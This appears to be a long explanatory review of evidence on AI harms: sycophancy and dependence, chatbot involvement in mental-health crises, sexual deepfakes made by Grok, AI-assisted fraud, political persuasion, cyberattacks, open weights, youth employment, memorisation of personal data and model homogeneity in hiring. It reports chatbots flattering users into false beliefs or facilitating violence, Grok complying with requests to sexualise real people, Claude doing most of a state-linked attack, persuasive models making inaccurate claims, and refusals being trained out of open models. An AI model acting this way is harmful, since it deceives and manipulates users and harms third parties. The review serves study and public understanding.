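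Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average only where users had already acted against their values or judgement, often with signs of regret. Users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversations favourably. This supports the view that sycophancy is a product of human approval, but a further test complicates it. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers and used it to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. Its choices weakened the user's judgement about as often as the unselected answers did, so the reward model neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

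### Emotional dependence, crises and deaths

Some people treat a chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which users of a companion app felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend. Such an attachment can end because of a software update. When the company behind one companion app, Replika, changed its policy, users reported mourning the companion they had known.

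It's harder to tell whether chatbots make people lonelier. In a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025, the heaviest users among 981 participants were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

The same difficulty affects the evidence on crises. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. These figures show how many people in distress use chatbots, but not how many became distressed because of one, and some may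 have found help through it.

Court cases provide more detail about far fewer people. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Lawsuits can reveal chat logs that researchers would not otherwise see. But a complaint is one side's account, and a log covers only part of a person's life. A log can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous reply, but that doesn't prove the person would have lived if the reply had been different.

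Ifländer and colleagues summarise a study of more than 391,000 messages between chatbots and people who had experienced harm. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in a third of the conversations involving violent thoughts, the chatbot facilitated violence. The study shows that chatbots failed repeatedly in situations where failure is dangerous. Because it included only people who had come to harm, it can't show how common such harm is or how many people had similar conversations safely.

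A theoretical result suggests how a chatbot could make a delusion worse. Chandra and colleagues (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot and found that the user could still spiral into a false belief, even when the chatbot never hallucinated and the user knew about the sycophancy. A chatbot can mislead a user with true statements alone if it mentions only those that fit what the user already suspects.

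Chatbots have therefore quite likely worsened some people's delusions and crises, but no estimate of how many people is available. An experiment that exposed vulnerable people to a harmful chatbot would be unethical. Researchers could learn more by measuring the mental health of large groups of people before they start using chatbots and following them over time, or by comparing users before and after a company makes its model less sycophantic.

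### When AI helps learning and mood

Chatbots can also improve people's mental health. In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Heinz and colleagues gave Therabot, a therapy chatbot, to some of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more in the Therabot group than among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and the research team monitored the conversations for safety. The result is encouraging for supervised therapy chatbots but provides little evidence about general chatbots that nobody monitors.

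Some learners benefit too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on their own than those who learned without it, though the study covered only six doctors. The software only highlights areas on the screen, so the trainee still has to steer the camera and judge what it shows, whereas a programmer can paste in finished code without thinking about the problem.

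The ease of getting help also seems to matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. A test without AI may give people a reason to keep practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for people linked to two elite contests that require entrants to work without AI. The contests may have motivated them to use AI as a tutor, or may have admitted people who already did.

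Developers can make their chatbots less flattering. Cheng's team found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical, according to Stanford. But developers have a commercial incentive not to make such changes, because participants in the team's experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

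## Deliberate misuse of AI systems

Deliberate misuse often harms people who don't use AI, unlike overreliance, which mostly harms those who do. For example, a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her may never have used a chatbot. About one in ten of the UCL researchers named malicious use as their main worry, and almost as many named misinformation. The evidence that misuse already causes harm is strong for sexual images, fairly good for fraud, and much weaker for political influence, although that has probably had the most attention.

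### Misuse, inappropriate use and accident

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as distinct from inappropriate use and accidents. Suppose a bank has a telephone assistant with a lifelike voice. If a thief uses the same voice software to pose as a customer's son and ask for money, that is misuse. If the bank lets the assistant advise customers on their divorces, that is inappropriate use. If the assistant transcribes an account number incorrectly and pays a stranger, that is an accident.

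Because the same damage can occur with or without intent, Saeri and colleagues gave their experts two separate categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what a system can do, such as deceive people or break into computers, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a system with the wrong goals or an unintended failure. Saeri and colleagues admit that the two categories overlap in practice.

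People also disagree about who counts as a misuser. One researcher in the UCL survey, quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues, dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about "how people deploy way more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". The researcher named armed forces and profit-hungry companies as well as "bad actors". Using AI to raise profits wouldn't usually count as misuse, though, unless the company set out to harm or deceive someone.

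### What AI changes for an attacker

People forged photographs, ran scams and spread propaganda long before AI. What AI changes is mainly the economics. An attack on many people makes money if

chance of success × gain > cost per attempt.

Suppose a scam takes $5,000 from one target in every 1,000, or $5 per target on average. The scammer loses money if a worker's time costs $20 per target, but makes $4.50 per target if a chatbot can do the same work for 50 cents, and can then target a million more people. Lower costs also make it worthwhile to attack people with less to steal.

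AI reduces the skill an attacker needs, because a model can write fluent Portuguese or working code for someone who can do neither. It can also tailor each message to its target in a mass attack, which people are too slow to do by hand. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues with 101 participants, 54% clicked a link in emails that an AI system had personalised automatically. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while only 12% clicked a link in generic emails.

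Unreliability keeps AI out of many legitimate jobs, but it is less of an obstacle to using AI for crime. An airline can't let an AI agent mishandle 40% of its refund requests, whereas a fraudster expects most attempts to fail anyway, and the failures mostly harm other people.

AI helps less with the rest of a criminal's work. A fraudster must still collect and launder the money, and a propagandist must still find an audience.

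### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok scandal

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. After xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, users could ask that account to alter a photograph of a real person, and it posted the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The surge began when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The reporters used two AI models to analyze 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate,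 a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualized images of men, women and children.

The group found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000 images, and estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 overall. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

X restricted the account's image tools to paying users on 8 January and said a week later that it would no longer allow anyone to request pictures of real people in revealing clothes, but the abuse continued. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these conversations. One person checked all of the flagged conversations and confirmed that in 1,526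 a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented.

An earlier study, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*, covered images from the last week of December. The four estimates differ widely, mainly because they are counts of different things.

| Study | Period | Sample | What it counted | Share |
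|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | About 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | About 3% |

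The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared directly, because an image of an imaginary adult in a swimsuit could count in the first three studies but not in the last. X's restrictions probably reduced the abuse, but these figures don't show by how much. The first three studies also can't show how many of the people pictured were real and had not consented.

About 81% of the people targeted in the later study appeared to be women. The model that labelled the targets classed 23% of them as private individuals, but that figure is very rough because the model agreed with human judges on a person's public role only 52% of the time. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half, so banning the most active accounts would have prevented a good deal of the abuse.

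Fontana and colleagues argue that the product's design made the abuse easier. Previously, someone who wanted such a picture had to find a special tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, all of this happened in one public exchange. The scale of the abuse on X suggests they are right. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work than a still image.

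Fake sexual images harm victims even when nobody believes they are real. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people affected by image-based sexual abuse, who described distress, isolation and broken relationships. They also cite a 2024 test in which researchers reported sexual images on X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed similar images reported for copyright infringement.

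Nearly a quarter of the UCL researchers' free-text answers were about people misusing AI, but the Grok case makes it hard to blame users alone. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, as Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The European Commission opened an investigation in early 2026 and had not decided the case by early December.

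An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, NewsIreland.EU reported in *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but a study of three forums, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new US law had not reduced activity on them.

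### Fraud

The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Internet crime of all kinds led to more than a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). Complaints involving AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

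The FBI warns that these figures may be too low. They very likely are, since victims often can't tell whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, and many don't know that they are victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes an operation that warned 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom had not realised it was a scam.

The figures could also exaggerate the effect of AI, because some of the scammers in complaints that mention AI would have stolen the same money by older methods. Nobody has a good estimate of how much fraud AI has added.

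AI could help with romance scams, in which a scammer befriends someone online over weeks or months, then persuades them to invest in a fake scheme. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Most were low-level workers, and many were victims of trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, largely from scripts. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money. The interviews suggested that language models were already widely used, including for translation.

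The team then tested whether a model could build trust alone. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with what they thought were two people, one of whom was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. The study is small, and carrying out a request in an experiment is very different from handing over one's savings, but the result suggests that a model can replace the workers who do most of the labour. Syndicates would then need fewer trafficked people but could approach far more victims.

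Filters are a poor defence against this kind of fraud. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular filters on romance-scam conversations, and the filters detected none of them. The messages are friendly and supportive, and nothing in them is harmful until somebody asks for money. Banks can act at that stage, whether or not AI wrote the messages. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to intervene in 3,900 cases in which criminals tried to steal a total of $1.16 billion. The FBI and its partners froze $679 million of that money.

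### Political persuasion and influence operations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether AI can change people's political views. Its experiments involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Most participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people no model had tried to persuade.

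Conversations with the model changed people's views about 40% to 50% more than a short written message did. At least a third of the effect remained a month later. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the model moved people's views by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at first.

Personalising the arguments added less than one point to their effect, which undermines a common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting what it knows about each of them. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue by up to 27%. The most successful models filled their answers with factual claims, many of them wrong. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

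Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments before real elections and published them in *Nature*. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the effect of video adverts that other researchers tested in earlier campaigns. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about ten points.

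Participants in both studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and many were paid to do so. A real campaign must first get people's attention, which is difficult with voters who dislike politics. These experiments show how persuasive a model can be once someone is talking to it.

Real influence operations have had mixed success in reaching people. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian group ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of its claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a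 dozen outlets, but its AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

OpenAI can describe only the operations it caught that used its own product. The groups reached people through a research centre and news outlets, which lent them credibility, but had little success with mass-produced comments.

Domestic political campaigns can buy an audience for AI-generated content. By one count, reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026), they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the roughly $60,000 spent in 2024. About 90% of the adverts came from groups affiliated with Republicans.

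Much of the AI use in political adverts was not misuse. Some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage, which misleads nobody about anything important. Others invented events, such as a monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose it. None of these figures measures whether the adverts changed any votes.

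### Whether fears of AI misinformation are exaggerated

Many experts fear AI-made falsehoods. Saeri's panel put false information among the five most severe risks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, national-security professionals ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown. AI can increase the supply of misinformation, they wrote, but the internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people see very little of them. A small minority who distrust mainstream institutions actively look for them and already find them easily. More realistic fakes would add little, since a real photograph with a false caption already fools people who want to believe it. Personalised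 messages would also have limited effect, they argued, because persuasion is hard and the sender must still get each message to the right person.

Evidence from the 2024 elections largely supported them. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For example, some candidates used AI to translate their speeches. They concluded that most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI. The argument also fits the Iranian comments that few people noticed and the finding that personalisation adds less than one point.

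The persuasion experiments are harder to reconcile with the argument of Simon and colleagues, who assumed that political messages have small effects. This is true of most adverts, but a conversation with a model can have a considerably larger effect. Distribution isn't a problem for chatbots either, because hundreds of millions of people already go to them with questions. The company that runs a popular chatbot can control what it tells users more easily than a foreign spy agency can, so the greatest potential for AI persuasion may lie with the owners of the largest chatbots. No study has yet shown one of these companies using its chatbot to swing an election.

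The argument about supply also doesn't apply to other kinds of misuse. A sexual deepfake harms the person in it even if only ten people see it, and a scam can succeed by fooling one person. After the images became free and easy to create on X, output rose fourteenfold within days, although Musk's posts advertised the feature and many of the images were harmless. People already wanted such pictures, but cost and effort had limited how many they made.

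### Cyberattacks

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

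At that steady percentage, 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 if the same percentage applied to 2025. The number exploited therefore rose roughly in line with the total. If AI had found only obscure flaws that no attacker cared about, the share would have fallen. The figure may also rise, since attackers can still exploit flaws that researchers recorded in the autumn.

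These statistics don't show that criminals used AI to find or exploit the flaws, or how much damage they did. Much of the increase comes from defenders looking harder. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But a flaw is useful only to attackers until somebody fixes it, and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

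In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. It also reported that Claude's output sometimes listed supposedly stolen passwords that didn't work, and such hallucinations can hinder an attack.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. But the test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

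### Dual use and openly released models

A capability is dual-use if it serves both helpful and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. The dense, factual style that makes a model persuasive can spread falsehoods, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. Developers usually can't remove the harmful use without removing the helpful one.

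Developers therefore try to control who uses a model and for what. They train it to refuse plainly harmful requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian groups. All this depends on the model running on the developer's own computers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the developer seeing what they do with it, and can remove its refusals with some further training.

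Supporters of open release have strong arguments. Researchers need a model's weights to study it properly. Hospitals can use an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and poorer countries can adapt one to their own languages. Open models also stop a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone may come to depend on. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes a surge in software contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which it links indirectly to open AI tools. But it concedes that evidence on the benefits of the most advanced open models is limited and that releasing them can make misuse easier.

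Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with them than with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. This is a sensible test, and the result varies with the type of misuse.

Open models add a lot to the risk of sexual deepfakes. Fontana and colleagues cite a study that found many downloadable models for making non-consensual images of people, and no company can close the accounts of those who use them. Keeping a model closed prevents misuse only if the company that runs it tries to. xAI ran Grok on its own computers and could have stopped its use for sexual deepfakes at any time.

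Whether a model is open matters more for political persuasion than for romance scams, because closed models will already hold the friendly conversations that scams require. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model to persuade, and it became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a far larger closed model. A group with modest resources could do the same without any company noticing.

Cyberattacks are the most difficult case. Defenders benefit from open models too, especially small organisations that can't pay for the best closed ones. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before everyone has the same tools. This is a good reason for developers to delay releasing the weights of models that can carry out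 attacks alone, but not much of a reason to keep weaker models closed.

Most UCL respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, even though many feared malicious use. These views are compatible if respondents thought control by a few companies was the greater danger, or that criminals would gain little from the models of the time. They answered long before any model could break into a company's network unaided, so nobody knows whether they would want the weights of such a model published.

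## Harms from systems that work as intended

An AI system can do harm even when it makes no mistakes and nobody misuses it. Suppose a phone company trains a model to answer customers' questions. Tests show that it answers as well as the staff do, so the company stops hiring call handlers. The company has broken no law, and its customers may be happier, but people who would have started their careers there now have to look elsewhere. No test of the model could reveal this harm, because a test only compares the model's answers with the right ones.

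The harms from a system that works as intended depend on facts outside the model, such as who used to do the work it now does, whose writing it was trained on, who can afford to build it and how many other firms use it. The UCL researchers' worries about jobs, privacy and the concentration of power are largely about such harms.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in August 2025) uses these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed.

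Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations therefore had 89 at the end, when they would have had 110 if they had kept pace:

1 − 89/110 = 19%.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so the records show no sign of mass job loss.

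Employers are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young workers already in those jobs are not losing them more often than before. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) similarly found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find a new job.

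Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge from experience. Using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, they also separated occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Youth employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second, although later usage data made the pattern in the second group less clear.

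Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a paper by Tucker at the US Census Bureau, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped almost immediately, which raises some doubt that ChatGPT was the cause, since few employers could have reorganised their work around it within months.

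### Rival explanations and studies that find no effect

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think it is a mistake to blame AI for the fall in job postings in occupations exposed to it. They found that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and this timing fits rising interest rates better, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the fall in youth employment, but found no evidence that monetary policy explains the sudden drop in hiring.

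Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. When they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the result barely changed. But adjusting for education cut the difference between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points, which was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Jobs that require degrees are often the ones AI can do, so it is hard to tell whether this adjustment removed a rival explanation or part of AI's effect.

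Youth employment has fallen by similar amounts without AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young workers in industries exposed to generative AI with older workers and with other industries. On this measure, youth employment fell by about 16% in the recent period, 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession. But exposed industries also cut older workers in those recessions, and the recent fall is larger than in most periods without a downturn. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the recent fall to AI from their data.

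The strongest evidence against AI as the cause of falling employment among young people comes from Denmark, because it compares employers that use AI with employers that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbots had changed neither pay nor hours by more than 2% on average. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

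The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents could do much useful work. An employer without AI might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI soon, or because it is losing business to firms that already use it. The evidence from inside firms is mixed. A US study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which Meng and Chen cite, found that firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring.

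Newer studies have found little effect of AI on unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 had not risen significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when the study included people who wanted a job but weren't searching for one. Yale's Budget Lab found no link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These results can be consistent with the payroll data, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is not unemployed.

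Studies that find no effect on employment may also be too imprecise to detect one. US workers spent 4% to 6% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working time. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) considered the extreme case in which employers turn all the saved time into job cuts, which would remove roughly 36 hours of employment for every 100 hours of AI use. When they repeated the Budget Lab's comparison, the data were compatible with a loss of up to about 39 hours per 100, so the data couldn't rule out even the extreme case. That case would, however, remove only about 2% of all work.

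It's fairly clear that young Americans are finding it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI, and AI is probably part of the reason, though how large a part is unknown. Rodgers and Kassens, in a study summarised by CIO Dive, attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI skills. But they also describe employers keeping their current staff and hiring few new people, which hurts the young whatever the cause.

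### Memorised text and personal data

A language model can harm the people whose words it learned from. If a passage appears many times in the training data, the model can reduce its error by storing the passage nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, in which the model completes a passage from the words just before it, from associative memorisation, in which the model can produce a person's phone number from a clue such as their name alone.

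Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues correctly, because there is no list of what a model has memorised. A model that reproduces a long passage exactly has almost certainly memorised it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a passage may still be stored even if the model fails to reproduce it. Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences memorised, which came from different models and methods, ranged from 0.1% to 10%.

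*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested three open models on about 1,000 passages from each training dataset, with ten attempts per passage. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly in about 1% to 2% of attempts. Repetition in the data made a large difference for one model, Comma, whose rate was 0.9% for passages that occurred once and 48.5% for those that occurred at least ten times, although only 26 passages were that common. OLMo 3's rate for passages that occurred at least ten times was 2.8%.

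An average memorisation rate of 1% or 2% can hide extreme cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book so thoroughly that the book's first few words were enough to extract nearly all of it.

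Models memorise personal data too. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found that six small open models repeated details such as e-mail and IP addresses from their training data. The larger models did this more, but even the smallest did it often.

A model that repeats somebody's real e-mail address has given a correct answer, so a test of accuracy can't detect this harm. Whether it does damage depends on who receives the address and whether its owner wanted it to be public. Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting repeated passages before training. That wouldn't help a novelist who loses readers to a model that has memorised none of her books but writes well in the same genre. She objects that a company used her work without asking, and most UCL researchers agreed that creators should at least be able to opt out.

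### The cost of building models

Training a leading model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers needs to recover $10 from each, while one with a million customers needs to recover $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. It also collects more conversations and ratings to train on. Universities don't have this income and have far less data.

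*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that raises costs about 80-fold in five years. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. Universities were still the main source of highly cited research, so large-model development has become more concentrated than the research behind it.

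Researchers outside AI companies depend on what the companies publish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed Anthropic's data to find out where AI replaces people's work. Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine why different companies' models give such similar answers, because the companies keep training details secret. If a company stopped sharing such data, research that might embarrass it would become harder.

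Most UCL respondents thought the industry has too much influence over research priorities. The figures on cost and market share support the worry that a few companies could abuse their position, but they don't show how often companies have done so. The same spending has also produced tools that researchers everywhere now use.

### Similar answers from different models

A good answer can still do harm if everyone gets the same one. Jiang and colleagues found that a single model tends to repeat itself, and that different models give similar answers to the same open-ended request. The average similarity between two models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though that is less surprising because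 they come from one company.

Making the models choose their words more randomly increased variety only a little. With a sampling method designed for this purpose, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. Possible reasons include shared training data and training on one another's output.

The models are clearly repetitive, but the study can't show how much more repetitive they are than human writers, because it doesn't compare them with people. Its only baseline is random pairs of answers to different requests, and any two answers to the same request will be more alike than those. If 50 people each wrote a metaphor about time, quite a few would probably choose a river too.

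### Ten employers and one model

Sameness can be more serious when models make decisions. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If each employer tosses a coin for every applicant, the chance that all ten reject the same person is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of the same pool of applicants. If they all use the same model in the same way, they reject the same half, so 50% of applicants are rejected by all ten. The average applicant receives five rejections whether or not the employers share a model, and an auditor who checked a single employer would see no difference.

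The coin toss exaggerates the contrast because it assumes that employers decide independently. Real employers read the same CVs and agree about many of them. Suppose instead that half of the applicants are strong and that each employer judges applicants correctly 80% of the time. Each employer then rejects 20% of the strong applicants and 80% of the weak ones, which is still half overall.

| How the ten employers decide | Applicants rejected by all ten | Strong applicants rejected by all ten |
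|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Each judges separately and is 80% right | 5.4% | About 1 in 10 million |
| All use one model that is 80% right | 50% | 20% |

The shared model is as accurate as the separate employers, but its mistakes are much worse for the people they affect. A strong applicant it misjudges gets no interviews, whereas one whom a single employer misjudges will almost certainly get an interview at another.

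The 50% figure also holds only if all ten employers give the model the same information and use the same cut-off. In practice, their job descriptions and prompts would differ, and even small changes to a prompt can alter a model's decisions. If the employers used different models, the result would probably lie between the extremes. Jiang and colleagues studied open-ended writing, so their results don't show whether different hiring models reject the same people.

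The number of vacancies matters too. Each person can take only one job, so if the ten employers have more jobs than there are people in the favoured half, some employers will have to go back to applicants they rejected. They won't need to do this when jobs are scarce.

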